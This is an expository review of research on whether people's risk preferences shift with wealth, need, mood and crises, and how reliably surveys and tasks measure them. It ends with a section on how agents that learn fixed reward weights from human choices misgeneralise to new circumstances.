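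Sahm's result supports constant relative risk aversion, which is a different claim from constant reward weights. The survey states the risky job's outcomes as fractions of income, so the stakes grow with the respondent's income. Someone with a relative risk aversion of 2 is indifferent between their current income and a job that is equally likely to double it or cut it by a third. At an income of $30,000, that is an even chance of gaining $30,000 or losing $10,000 a year. In the table, the same person faces those dollar amounts at three incomes.

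| Income | After a win | After a loss | Certainty equivalent of the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $50,000 | $10,000 | −$3,333 |
| $30,000 | $60,000 | $20,000 | $0 |
| $60,000 | $90,000 | $50,000 | +$4,286 |

The person refuses at $20,000 and accepts at $60,000 with the same utility function. As with logarithmic utility, a linear model of dollar gains could match these choices only if its weight on variance changed with income.

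Risk tolerance fell by about 1.7 per cent with each year of age and rose by 9 per cent for every ten-point rise in an index of consumer confidence. Confidence rose enough between October 1992 and February 2000 to raise predicted tolerance by 36 per cent. The effect of confidence faded within months, and a person's own income and wealth don't explain it, since the model includes them separately.

Only 45 per cent of Sahm's respondents answered the gambles in more than one wave, usually years apart. The model also treats any change it can't link to a recorded circumstance as response error. Sahm acknowledges that this probably hides some short-lived changes in attitude. Because the model fits one income effect for everybody, opposite effects just above and just below a need threshold could cancel out.

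Two other surveys give personal finances a larger role. Andersen, Lau and colleagues (2008), in *Lost in state space*, repeated a risk task with many of the same Danish adults over 17 months. They found that people did not generally become more or less cautious, but that risk attitudes did vary with people's finances. Other economists have cited the study as evidence that risk attitudes are stable. They were stable on average, but an average can stay the same while individuals change in opposite directions.

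Jung and Treibich (2014), in *Is Self-Reported Risk Aversion Time Varying?*, followed Japanese adults from 2003 to 2010 and found that their self-reported risk aversion changed with shocks to income and health. But people whose answers changed hardly altered their risky behaviour. The changes in risk aversion may have been too small or brief to affect behaviour, or people's answers may have reflected their mood at the time of the interview.

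### What a portfolio can reveal

Household investments are real decisions about large sums, so they avoid the problem of hypothetical answers. *Do Wealth Fluctuations Generate Time-Varying Risk Aversion?* (Brunnermeier and Nagel, 2006) used about 20 years of data from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which follows American households, to test a popular theory in finance. The theory is that people get used to a level of spending and become more risk-averse as their wealth falls toward the amount needed to sustain it.

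In their model, a household keeps enough in safe assets to pay for its habitual spending and invests the rest in shares. If it needs K in safe assets and has liquid wealth W, the fraction it holds in shares is

1 − K/W

If K is $60,000, the fraction is 25 per cent when wealth is $80,000, 40 per cent at $100,000 and 50 per cent at $120,000. A household with constant relative risk aversion and no habit would hold the same fraction at all three wealth levels, other things being equal.

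Brunnermeier and Nagel found that among households that already owned shares, changes in wealth had almost no effect on the fraction of wealth held in shares, and if anything a slightly negative one. Households that gained wealth were more likely to enter the stock market and less likely to leave it. But a fixed cost of investing in shares would keep poorer households out of the market even if everyone had constant relative risk aversion.

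Many households also go for long periods without trading. Suppose a household has $50,000 in shares and $50,000 in cash. If the shares gain $10,000 and nobody trades, the fraction in shares rises to 54.5 per cent. If the household inherits $10,000 and leaves it in cash, the fraction falls to 45.5 per cent. Wealth rises by the same amount in both cases, and neither change in the fraction is evidence about the household's attitude to risk. Brunnermeier and Nagel estimated what each portfolio would have looked like without any trading, and the actual portfolios were close to those estimates. When they allowed for slow adjustment, they found a small positive effect of past wealth changes, but the evidence for it was weak.

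A change in investors' beliefs about returns can also look like a change in their attitude to risk. In the standard portfolio model, the fraction of wealth held in shares equals the expected excess return (the return above the safe rate) divided by the product of relative risk aversion and the variance of returns. With an expected excess return of 4 per cent a year, a standard deviation of 20 per cent and a relative risk aversion of 2, an investor holds half their wealth in shares. Halving the expected excess return cuts this to a quarter, and so does doubling the risk aversion.

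Background wealth, such as a house, a business or future earnings, can also affect how much of their liquid wealth people put in shares. An investor might always want 40 per cent of total wealth in shares, and have $50,000 in liquid wealth and future earnings that are as safe as a bond and worth another $50,000. They would put $40,000 in shares, or 80 per cent of their liquid wealth. If their liquid wealth doubled, they would want $60,000 in shares, which is only 60 per cent. This fall could offset the effect that the habit theory predicts. Brunnermeier and Nagel controlled for earnings, housing and business wealth and found that doing so made little difference.

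Their conclusion is open to dispute. A fall in income can change a household's portfolio separately from a fall in wealth, and accounting for this in the same American data can restore a relation between wealth and risk aversion. Paya and Wang studied British households in *Wealth fluctuations and investment in risky assets*, included pension wealth, and found that the answer depended on the measure.

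### A desperation threshold

Surveys of shareholders leave out most people who struggle to pay rent, and a need threshold should matter most to them. De Courson and colleagues set out to test whether such a threshold affects ordinary households in Britain and France. They assume that everyone has the same utility function, in which x is the household's resources relative to what it needs for its basic needs:

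U(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) when x is below 0

U(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) + x/50 when x is above 0

The first term is an S-shaped curve that rises from nearly 0 to nearly 1 around the threshold. The second term adds a smaller, steady benefit from further resources. Below the threshold, the curve gets steeper as resources rise, so a gain matters more than an equal loss. Just above the threshold, the curve flattens, so a loss matters more than an equal gain.

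De Courson and colleagues asked survey respondents to choose between an even chance of €800 or nothing and sure amounts from €100 to €700, in steps of €100. The table gives the predicted answers if x is measured in hundreds of euros, which puts the switch between caution and boldness where they put it. For someone €400 below the threshold, for example, winning gives a utility of 1.062 and losing gives 0.018. The average is 0.540, the same utility as a sure €415.

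| Resources relative to the threshold | Certainty equivalent | Gambles accepted, out of seven |
|---|---|---|
| −€1,000 | €724 | 7 |
| −€600 | €585 | 5 |
| −€400 | €415 | 4 |
| −€200 | €245 | 2 |
| €0 | €140 | 1 |
| +€200 | €196 | 1 |
| +€500 | €384 | 3 |

Risk-taking therefore follows a V-shape, with its lowest point near the threshold. The switch to more risk-taking comes about €400 below the threshold because the gamble can only add money, and a sure €400 is just enough to reach safety from there. The utility function stays the same, so the change in risk-taking is a risk response in Lybbert's terms.

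Surveys measure resources imprecisely, and people's needs differ, so researchers may be unable to tell who is just above the threshold and who is just below it. De Courson and colleagues therefore made a second, less demanding prediction, that risk-taking should vary more among people with few resources, because that group includes both very cautious and very bold people.

They preregistered both predictions and tested them on 472 adults, 240 in Britain and 232 in France, who could answer a survey every month for a year from September 2022. They measured "objective" resources as household income relative to the previous month's costs for rent or mortgage, water, energy and local taxes. They measured "subjective" resources from people's estimates of their risk of destitution and of losing suitable housing or work. The two measures correlated at only 0.27.

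On average, people accepted 2.31 of the seven gambles, and those who found it easier to manage financially accepted more. The table shows how common extreme answers were. An answer is "bold" if the person accepted more than four gambles, which means turning down a sure amount larger than the gamble's average payoff, and "cautious" if the person accepted none.

| Answers | Bold | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
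| All (4,882) | 6.0% | 17.4% |
| Lowest 5% in objective resources (242) | 8.4% | 34.7% |
| Lowest 5% in subjective resources (243) | 12.0% | 23.7% |

The evidence for the second prediction is strong. Compared with the full sample, the variance of risk-taking was 37 per cent higher among the 5 per cent of respondents with the lowest objective resources, and 44 per cent higher among the 5 per cent with the lowest subjective resources. Risk-taking varied less than average among the richest 5 per cent, so people at the extremes of the resource scale weren't simply giving extreme answers. A modeller who fitted a single risk parameter to the poorest respondents would describe them as more cautious than average and miss those who take bets even at bad odds.

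The evidence for the V-shape is weaker. In a model of two connected straight lines, risk-taking fell and then rose as subjective resources increased, and both slopes remained significant after correction for multiple tests. But only 3.9 per cent of answers lay to the left of the bend, although a bend with 11 per cent of answers to its left fitted almost as well and also gave a V. A smooth curve through the same data did not fit significantly better than a straight line. With objective resources, the smooth curve was nearly straight, and in the two-line model the slope below the bend was indistinguishable from zero.

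The number of bold answers at the bottom is also small. Twelve per cent of 243 answers is about 29, and since people answered ten surveys on average, those 29 may come from far fewer people.

De Courson and colleagues suggest that the V-shape appears with subjective resources but not objective ones because people judge their own position better than the survey does. The objective measure leaves out savings. A household whose bills exceed its income for a month may have plenty in the bank, while one with no savings or credit can't spend more than it earns. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results. They also suggest that panic from another cause could make someone both expect to become destitute and accept long odds. The V-shape would then reflect worry rather than need, and a fixed utility function of resources would be the wrong explanation.

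An earlier analysis of the same survey found some evidence that a person tended to take fewer risks when their income fell relative to their costs. The threshold model allows for this if most people were above the threshold and falling towards it, since the number of gambles in the table of predictions drops from three at +€500 to one at zero. But a dislike of risk that grows steadily as money runs short would produce the same drop without any threshold.

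The threshold may also change how people trade money against danger. *Why is violence high and persistent in deprived communities?* (de Courson, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2023) simulates agents who can steal, fight or submit, and who lose heavily for every period they spend below the threshold. Stealing loses resources on average, yet it is generally the best choice below the threshold. Agents just above it do best by being ready to fight, which deters thieves but risks injury. They accept physical danger to protect their money, so a single "risk" weight would describe them badly. An agent's best choice also depends on its neighbours, and two equally poor simulated communities can settle at very different levels of violence because one was poorer in the past.

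### The days before a benefit payment

Benefit payments let researchers study shortage without waiting for people to become rich or poor. *Temporal Instability of Risk Preference among the Poor* (Akesaka, Eibich and colleagues, 2021) examines a period when the US government paid Social Security, the state pension, on or just before the 3rd of each month. Earlier research found that recipients' spending and food consumption jumped on payday, which suggests that many had been running short. Akesaka and colleagues used the same lifetime-income gambles as Sahm to compare people interviewed just before payday with those interviewed just after.

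Among people who relied on Social Security for more than half their household income, average risk tolerance was 0.43 standard deviations higher before payday than after it. Better-off recipients showed no such pattern. The people interviewed before payday were not the same as those interviewed afterwards, but interview dates seem to have been effectively random, so the two groups should have been alike in other ways. In Japan, where public pensions arrive on the 15th of every second month, older people also became more tolerant of risk just before payday. That timing helps to rule out rent and other bills due at the start of each month as an explanation.

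This contradicts Sahm less directly than it seems to. She looked at differences in income across years and estimated a single effect for people at every level of wealth. A change that lasts a few days and affects only people who depend on benefits would mostly appear as response error in her estimates.

De Courson and colleagues count the payday result in favour of a desperation threshold, because people are most likely to be below it just before they are paid. But the gamble fits this reading poorly, because it concerns a job that could either double or reduce their income for life, which wouldn't help them meet their needs before payday. An expected payment also leaves lifetime income unchanged, so a person with a fixed utility function over lifetime income should give the same answer before and after payday.

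A change in mood fits the payday results better than a change in cognitive performance. Akesaka and colleagues found no difference in cognitive performance around payday. Before payday, however, American respondents who depended on benefits were more likely to be depressed, and Japanese respondents who depended on pensions felt more anxious about money and more deprived relative to others. These patterns are suggestive but don't prove the mechanism. Akesaka and colleagues also allow that preferences might be a stable function of a changing state, such as this week's income, but it is hard to establish what that state includes.

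### Crises, illness and the pandemic

Luigi Guiso, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales surveyed clients of an Italian bank in 2007, before the 2008 financial crisis, and again in June 2009. Dorlöchter and Amann report in *Risk preferences and economic shocks* that risk aversion rose both among clients who had suffered financial losses and among those who had not. According to Jung and Treibich, the changes in risk aversion were correlated with changes in the clients' portfolios, but not with changes in their wealth, spending habits or background risk. Guiso and colleagues then showed laboratory participants a horror film and found that fear could alter risk aversion.

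If fear explains the Italian results, a model that tracks only resources could not account for them. Sahm's finding on consumer confidence also suggests that resources alone are not enough, since people became more willing to take risks in good times regardless of what happened to their own money. By contrast, Weber and colleagues surveyed customers of a British online broker between September 2008 and June 2009 and found that measures of their risk preferences did not change. The customers' willingness to invest changed with their expectations of risk and return.

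Dorlöchter and Amann tried to isolate the effect of wealth on risk-taking from beliefs about the odds. They asked 194 economics students in Germany to imagine investing their entire wealth, either safely or in a gamble that would multiply it by 2.4 or 0.9. The students stated certainty equivalents at five probabilities, then imagined losing 20 per cent of their wealth and answered again. The probabilities were explicit both times, so the loss gave no reason to expect worse odds. For each student, Dorlöchter and Amann fitted a utility function to an answer from before the loss and used it to predict the answers afterwards.

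Of the 171 students Dorlöchter and Amann analysed, 86 were bolder after an imagined loss than predicted and 85 were more cautious. For 114, the shift was smaller than 10 per cent. Of the 57 with larger shifts, 37 became more cautious and 20 bolder, an imbalance that chance would produce about one time in thirty. But when Dorlöchter and Amann measured only how far the later answers differed from the predictions, without subtracting the earlier errors, the split was nearly even, at 32 to 29. The data give little sign of a general change in preferences. However, an imagined loss is unlikely to frighten anyone, so the experiment can't rule out the kind of effect that Guiso and colleagues describe.

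Studies of illness also disagree. Jung and Treibich describe research by Tison and colleagues in which cancer increased people's tolerance of risk and diabetes reduced it. In Sahm's data, risk tolerance fell by 9 per cent after a diagnosis of heart disease, stroke, cancer or lung disease. Among people who took part in every wave, it fell by 15 per cent, and only this second figure was clearly different from zero. Grouping these illnesses together could hide opposite effects.

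*Stability of Risk Preferences During COVID-19* (2022) lists eight earlier studies that compared people's choices before and during the pandemic, with conflicting results. Three found no significant change, two found less risk aversion, two found more, and one found that people became less risk-averse with gains but more so with losses. All eight used students and a single type of measure.

The 2022 study used four measures of risk-taking with Americans recruited online, 84 of them in February 2020 and 238 in three rounds after the declaration of a national emergency in March. Men became more cautious in the balloon-pumping game, but women didn't. Women became more cautious on questionnaires about social risks and seeking new experiences. Neither men nor women changed in a simple choice among six gambles. Whether the study found a change, and in whom, therefore depended on the measure.

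Each round also used different people, so the study can't show which individuals changed. And the questionnaires may have reflected a change in the world rather than in attitudes. A woman who said in March 2020 that she was less likely to go to an uninhibited party may have said so because the party had become more dangerous, even though she disliked danger no more than before.

Researchers have also reported shifts in risk attitudes after natural disasters and violence. A flood can reduce someone's savings, frighten them, and change how likely they think another flood is, all at once. Comparing insured and uninsured neighbours could help separate these effects. Both groups go through the same flood, but homeowners whose policies cover the damage keep most of their wealth, so a difference in risk attitudes that wasn't there before the flood would point to the lost money. Ideally, researchers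 would ask both groups about the same gambles before the flood as well, since people who buy insurance are probably more cautious to begin with.

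## How much of the observed change is measurement error?

A person who answers cautiously one year and boldly the next may have changed, or the question may measure risk attitude poorly. Repeated surveys will always show some change in answers, even if nobody's attitude changes. Researchers use a measure's test-retest reliability to estimate how much of this change to expect. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people, and the rest is random error.

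### Three kinds of measure

*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) pooled 33 panels that questioned the same people repeatedly, covering 579,114 respondents and 358 measures of risk preference. Propensity measures ask people how willing they are to take risks. Frequency measures ask how often they do risky things, such as drinking or smoking. Behavioural measures record choices between gambles or in games like the balloon task.

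| Kind of measure | Estimated reliability | 95% interval | Average correlation with others of its kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propensity | 0.61 | 0.52 to 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Frequency | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 | 0.21 |
| Behavioural | 0.25 | 0.17 to 0.34 | 0.20 |

Measures of different kinds correlated at about 0.1 or less, and the average correlation over all pairs was 0.17. Frequency measures varied most in reliability, from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for ethical risks. Among behavioural measures, which provide most of the laboratory evidence on risk-taking, even choices about investments had a reliability of only 0.33.

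Agreement also falls as the gap between two tests grows. Bagaïni and colleagues describe the correlation after t years as

r(t) = rel × [1 − c·(1 − s^t)]

where rel is the reliability, c is the share of the reliable variation that can change, and s is the fraction of that changeable part that carries over from one year to the next. Suppose c is 0.4 and s is 0.8. A propensity measure with a reliability of 0.61 then has a retest correlation of 0.56 after one year and 0.39 after ten. For a behavioural measure that starts at 0.25, the figures are 0.23 and 0.16. Bagaïni and colleagues did find a flatter decline for behavioural measures, but this need not mean that the attitudes behind them last longer, because a measure that is mostly noise has little agreement to lose.

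As in Sahm's model, short-lived changes in attitude count as error here. If people are bolder when hungry, and whether they are hungry at the interview is random, hunger lowers the measure's reliability. A reliability of 0.25 therefore doesn't show that the other 75 per cent of the variance is meaningless.

### A steady person on a noisy measure

Suppose scores on a gambling task average 50, with a standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of 0.25. Lasting differences between people then account for 25 of the variance of 100 and error for the other 75, so the standard deviation is 5 for lasting attitudes and 8.7 for errors. A woman whose attitude always stays at 55 would be bolder than 84 per cent of people.

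On any one test, she has a 28 per cent chance of scoring below the average of 50. If she takes the test twice, there is a 40 per cent chance that one score will be above average and the other below, and a 41 per cent chance that the two will differ by more than 10 points. An analyst who ignored measurement error would often conclude that she had changed from risk-taking to cautious, or the reverse. With a reliability of 0.61, someone who ranks equally high would have a 19 per cent chance of scoring on both sides of the average and a 26 per cent chance of scores more than 10 points apart.

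Measurement error also affects comparisons between people. If two people take the task and one scores higher, that person will score higher again on a retest only 58 per cent of the time, assuming normally distributed scores. At a reliability of 0.61, the figure is 71 per cent.

Zhu, Shou and Smithson (2025), in *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability*, recommend averaging over repeated tests because independent errors tend to cancel. Averaging n tests with a reliability of 0.25 gives a reliability of 0.25n/(1 + 0.25(n − 1)), so it would take twelve tests to reach 0.8, the conventional standard they cite. But averaging over twelve different days would also remove any effect of being hungry or short of money on some of those days.

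### Why noise alone doesn't separate two groups

Errors also cancel across people. Suppose an experimenter randomly assigns 100 people to each of two conditions and gives everyone the same task. If the conditions have no effect, the expected difference between the group averages is zero, however unreliable the task is. The difference will fall within about 2.8 points of zero in 95 per cent of such experiments, or within about 0.9 points if each group has 1,000 people.

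If one condition makes everyone 4 points bolder, the expected difference is 4 points, again regardless of reliability. Noise only makes the difference harder to see. Without error, the scores would have a standard deviation of 5 instead of 10, and 25 people per group would give the same precision as 100 do now. (Small noisy experiments do sometimes produce large differences by luck, and journals that prefer clear results will publish too many of them.)

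So low reliability is a weak objection to experiments that randomly imposed a need threshold, such as the stealing game, but a much stronger objection to claims about which individuals changed. In the example, comparing groups of 100 would usually detect a 4-point shift, but the difference between one person's two scores has a standard deviation of 12.2 from measurement error alone.

This argument assumes that errors are equally common in both conditions. Suppose a person prefers the gamble in 20 per cent of choices but picks at random 10 per cent of the time. They will take the gamble 23 per cent of the time. If hunger makes them careless, so that they pick at random 30 per cent of the time, they will take it 29 per cent of the time without any change in attitude. The same carelessness would make someone who prefers the gamble in 80 per cent of choices take it less often. In the hunger experiment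 by Levy and colleagues, cautious people took more risk when hungry and bold people took less. Extra carelessness would produce the same pattern. Repeating some choices within each session would help to distinguish carelessness from a change in attitude, since careless people contradict themselves more often.

### Ranks, averages and individuals

"Stable" can mean that people keep their positions relative to one another, that the group's average stays the same, or that each person answers similarly in different circumstances. The table uses three people and an error-free test to show how much the first two can differ.

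| | First test | Everyone shifts together | Two people trade places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious person | 30 | 45 | 50 |
| Middling person | 40 | 55 | 40 |
| Bold person | 50 | 65 | 30 |
| Average | 40 | 55 | 40 |
| Correlation with first test | – | 1 | −1 |

If three people each become 15 points bolder between two tests, their rank order is perfectly stable, but a constant-weight model fitted to the first test would be wrong about all three. If two people instead trade places, the average hides the change. *Intertemporal stability of survey-based measures of risk and time preferences* (Drichoutis and Vassilopoulos, 2018) reports on a panel followed over three waves from 2013 to 2015. All six of its measures were very stable in aggregate but unstable for individuals. People may have changed in offsetting ways, but noisy answers could also produce this pattern.

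To measure how a person responds to a change of state, researchers have to test that person in both states, preferably several times in each. A high retest correlation can't replace this. A group average can't either, because a 4-point average effect could mean 4 points for everyone or 8 points for half of them and none for the rest.

Schildberg-Hörisch (2018), in *Are Risk Preferences Stable?*, suggests treating a person's risk preference as a distribution instead of a single number. The mean persists but can drift with age or shift after an economic crisis or a natural disaster. The preference varies around that mean systematically with emotion, stress and self-control. This fits the evidence better than a single constant does, and it allows two people to keep their order on average while temporarily reversing it. Forecasting a person's choices also requires specifying how far a given state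 shifts that person's preference.

### Separating lasting shocks from error

A long panel can distinguish slow change from noise. Salamanca (2018), in *The Dynamic Properties of Economic Preferences*, a working paper from the Melbourne Institute, does this with

P(t) = P\*(t) + ε(t)

P\*(t) = α·P\*(t−1) + β·X(t) + η(t)

where P is the measured preference and P\* the underlying one. The error ε affects one year's answer only, while a shock η stays in the preference and fades at a rate set by α. X holds characteristics such as age and income.

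The method can separate error from change because error lowers the correlation between answers by the same proportion however far apart they are, while change lowers it further each year. Suppose answers a year apart correlate at 0.70. If the whole shortfall from 1 came from people changing, answers two years apart should correlate at about 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49. If most of it came from error, the two-year correlation might be 0.68. Dividing the two-year correlation by the one-year correlation cancels the error and gives α. Salamanca estimates α with a regression that uses the answer from two years ago to correct for error in last year's.

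Salamanca applied this correction to data from 2,964 people in a Dutch household survey, who rated statements such as "I want to be certain that my investments are safe." It raised α for risk aversion from 0.70 to 0.97. Measurement error made up about 30 per cent of the variance in the index, and each year's lasting shocks about 5 per cent. With α at 0.97, 86 per cent of a person's difference from the average would remain after five years, compared with 17 per cent at 0.70.

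Salamanca still rejects strict stability for risk aversion. Small shocks that last also add up, so an α of 0.97 implies a correlation of about 0.74 between underlying attitudes ten years apart. The estimates were less steady in smaller subsamples, where the yearly shocks' share of the variance ranged from zero to 19 per cent. The result is good evidence that self-reported attitudes to investment drift slowly, but it can't rule out quick, reversible responses to a state because the interviews were a year apart.

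### Does one attitude lie behind all the measures?

In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (2017), Frey, Pedroni and colleagues gave 39 measures of risk preference to 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 in Basel and Berlin, and retested 109 of the participants six months later. They looked for a general factor, R, that would explain what the measures had in common, much as general intelligence explains the tendency to do well on many different tests. R had a retest correlation of 0.85, compared with averages of 0.68 for propensity measures, 0.65 for frequency measures and 0.46 for behavioural measures.

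R therefore looks like a lasting trait, but it explained little or none of the variance in the behavioural tasks. When Frey and colleagues ranked people from boldest to most cautious on each of these tasks, people's average ranks were close to what random ranking would produce. Across all 39 measures, the full model explained 31 per cent of the variance, and R accounted for 61 per cent of that, or about a fifth of the total variance.

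Noise explains part of this, because unreliable measures can't correlate strongly even if they capture the same thing. The standard correction, which Zhu and colleagues set out, is

true correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

If two measures each have a reliability of 0.5, their observed correlation is half their true correlation. The table applies the formula to the average figures from both studies. For Frey and colleagues' study, it uses the six-month retest correlations as reliabilities.

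| Pair of measures | Bagaïni and colleagues: observed | Corrected | Frey and colleagues: observed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two propensity | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Two frequency | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Two behavioural | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Propensity and behavioural | 0.1 or less | 0.26 or less | 0.06 | 0.11 |

In both studies, people's stated willingness to take risks only weakly predicts their choices in tasks, even after correcting for measurement error. Frey and colleagues corrected each pair of measures separately and found the same weak relationship.

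The two studies disagree sharply about pairs of behavioural tasks. The figure of 0.80 is probably too high. People usually take both tasks in the same interview, so a passing mood raises the observed correlation. Changes in mood also lower the reliability by which that correlation is divided. Long surveys tend to ask about similar financial gambles, whereas Frey and colleagues' tasks ranged from lotteries to a traffic simulation. Dividing by a small reliability also magnifies any error in the reliability estimate, and Frey and colleagues cite advice against correcting measures with reliabilities below 0.7.

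Bagaïni and colleagues found that reliability explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in how strongly pairs of measures correlated. Whether the two measures were of the same kind and covered the same domain, such as gambling or health, mattered far more. This is evidence that measurement error is not the main reason the measures disagree. However, the finding is about why some pairs agree more than others, so it does not show how well the measures would agree without error.

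### One person, four tasks

Holzmeister and Stefan (2020), in *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited*, gave 198 students in Innsbruck four common tasks in random order in one 40-minute session, so the students' wealth and hunger can hardly have changed between tasks. In the bomb task, they collected boxes worth €0.50 each, knowing that one of the 100 boxes hid a bomb that would wipe out their earnings. In the other three, they compared a gamble with sure amounts, chose between pairs of lotteries, and picked one lottery from a menu of six.

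For each task, Holzmeister and Stefan estimated the group's constant relative risk aversion, φ. Someone with a given φ whose choices contain no noise should collect 100 × (1 − φ)/(2 − φ) boxes in the bomb task. The last column shows this number for each task's estimate.

| Task used to estimate φ | φ | Boxes predicted in the bomb task |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb | 0.63 | 27 |
| Gamble against sure amounts | 0.84 | 14 |
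| Pairs of lotteries | 0.60 | 28 |
| Menu of six lotteries | 0.39 | 38 |

The pairs of lotteries would accurately predict the average number of boxes people collect in the bomb task, but the sure amounts would predict about half that average and the menu would overpredict it by about 40 per cent. Predictions for individuals would be worse, since people's rankings on any two tasks correlated at only 0.22 to 0.37.

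The same people did every task, so random errors that average out can't explain why the group's estimates differ. But errors don't always average out in a fitted parameter, because they pull answers towards the middle of the range a task offers. The middle is 50 boxes in the bomb task, which implies a φ of 0, and between the third and fourth lotteries in the menu, which implies a φ of about 0.6. Holzmeister and Stefan fitted a separate noise level for each task, which should remove some of this distortion.

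Holzmeister and Stefan also asked the students how risky each choice felt. On average, students rated their choices as riskier in the tasks where their estimated risk tolerance was higher, so they seem to have known that they were taking more risk. In a simulation, people with a fixed φ plus random variation from task to task were more consistent across tasks than the real students were. Either the students' preferences depended on the task or the tasks measured different things. Holzmeister and Stefan point out that no experiment can test one of these possibilities without assuming something about the other.

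A risk parameter fitted to one task may therefore fail to predict choices in another, even when the person's state is identical. The θ that Okada and colleagues estimated from the foraging game might be a poor predictor of how the same player would choose between lotteries a minute later. A researcher who measures poor people with one task and rich people with another also can't attribute the difference to wealth. To isolate the effect of a state, researchers have to use the same task in each state they compare.

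## What can go wrong when an agent learns fixed weights from human choices?

An artificial agent that acts for someone often has to infer what they want from their past choices. It may then have to decide in circumstances that those choices never covered. If it uses constant reward weights, it can do things that the person would refuse to do.

### Caution in the wrong place

Suppose an agent watches people with 8 points play the last turn of the ten-point game, and learns the earlier weight of −0.22 on variance. It then plays the last turn for someone with 5 points. The variance penalty makes it take the sure 3, which guarantees a loss, when the gamble would have won half the time.

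More data from players with 8 points would only strengthen the agent's mistaken preference for the safe option. If it had learned from players with 5 points instead, it would gamble at 8 and win half the time instead of every time. Mixing the two groups doesn't help either. An agent with one fixed weight gambles with the same probability q in both states, so it wins with probability 1 − q/2 at 8 points and q/2 at 5. If the two states are equally common, it wins 50 per cent of the time on average, whatever q is. An agent that knows the target and plans for it wins every time at 8 points and half the time at 5, an average of 75 per cent.

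The agent could avoid this mistake by learning the person's goal, but choices at 8 points aren't enough to identify it. They fit a target of 9, 10 or 11 equally well, and they also fit a person who has no target and dislikes variance just as well. Choices at 5 points would separate a target from a dislike of variance, because all three targets favour the gamble there. To identify the target, the agent would also need to see choices at 6 and 7 points. If it wrongly settled on 11, it would gamble at 7 points, where the sure option guarantees a win.

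Planning helps only if the agent has roughly the right goal, and it can't learn that goal from people who were all in the same state. A designer who can't observe people in several states could at least have the agent ask before it acts in a new state.

### Risk attitude mistaken for value

An agent can also misread people whose attitudes never change. If a person exaggerates small probabilities, as prospect theory suggests, and the agent assumes they don't, it can explain their caution only by adjusting the weights on outcomes.

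Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, study this problem for robots that move among pedestrians. They use a probability weighting function with a similar shape to the one in the 1992 version of prospect theory:

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ)

With γ at 0.69, a 1 per cent chance of a collision counts as 5.7 per cent, while an even chance counts as 46 per cent. Suppose a person distorts probabilities in this way but is otherwise neutral to risk, and finds a collision as bad as losing 10 metres of progress. They will accept a 1 per cent chance of a collision only if the shortcut saves at least 0.57 metres. A robot that learns from this choice but assumes undistorted probabilities will infer that they find a collision as bad as losing 57 metres.

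The robot has learned the wrong value for a collision, but it still predicts the person's choices well as long as the risks stay near 1 per cent. When the chance of bumping into someone is 50 per cent, the robot requires a saving of 28 metres, while the person would accept about 5.

Tung and colleagues tested two learners in a simulation of a robot moving through corridors, doorways, intersections and open spaces. The robot could take seven actions, such as slowing down or turning left, and the researchers simulated each action 50 times per scene to get a distribution of outcomes. Five features described each outcome: clearance from pedestrians, how far pedestrians had to swerve, progress, smoothness and collisions. Simulated users then compared pairs of actions. Some users maximised expected utility, some followed prospect theory with the 1992 parameters, and some followed a stronger version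 with loss aversion of 3 instead of 2.25.

Tung and colleagues compared a learner that assumed expected utility with one that estimated the prospect theory parameters along with the reward weights. They scored both by regret, the value the user loses when the robot picks its preferred action instead of the user's, and plotted it against the number of comparisons, averaged over five runs. When users followed prospect theory, the second learner's regret fell steadily with more data, while the first learner's stayed higher. When users maximised expected utility, the first learner did better, because the second had to use some of its data to estimate parameters it didn't need.

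The experiment used only simulated users, and Tung and colleagues leave testing with real people for future work. Each learner did best with users who followed its own formula, which is close to what one would expect from the design, but real people may follow neither formula. These users also kept the same risk parameters in every scene, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when someone becomes bolder after a loss.

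Another problem is that the score counts the user's exaggerated fear of small risks as part of what they value. A person who learned that they were treating 1 per cent as 6 per cent might prefer the robot to use the true probability with their real dislike of collisions. The more flexible learner at least makes that possible, because it estimates the person's dislike of collisions separately from their distortion of probabilities.

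In an earlier study, *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with various biases, including short-sightedness, excessive optimism and a version of prospect theory, and had a robot infer their rewards. When the robot assumed that a biased person was rational apart from random noise, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. It did better when it assumed the right type of bias, even if it was wrong about how strong the bias was.

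A robot with the correct model often learned more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one. In one driving example, a rational driver behaves the same way whether or not they like speed, but a short-sighted driver starts to overtake only if they like speed, which reveals their preference.

In small random environments, every type of bias except prospect theory had at least one setting that revealed more about people's rewards than rational behaviour did. Prospect theory may have been the exception because Chan and colleagues modelled it by taking logarithms of gains and losses, which brings large and small rewards closer together and makes different people look alike. If real risk attitudes work the same way, a correct model would prevent the robot's mistakes without making people's rewards any easier to infer.

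### Stakes that overrun a rule

In a linear reward, enough of one feature can make up for any fixed amount of another. This poorly describes someone who trades convenience against privacy in small matters but would never let an assistant send out their medical records. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) works out what happens when an agent with fixed weights has to serve such people.

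Their agent chooses between completing a task and observing a rule of conduct, such as sending a document or withholding it. Let u_T be how much the task is worth and u_C how much the rule matters in that situation. The agent completes the task with probability

f = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_T·u_T − θ_C·u_C)))

where θ_T and θ_C are fixed weights. This is the softmax rule applied to a linear reward. Brennan and colleagues prove that if θ_T is above zero, f rises with u_T and approaches 1, however much the rule matters. If θ_T is zero, the agent ignores the value of the task and never completes it more than half the time, even where people nearly always want it done.

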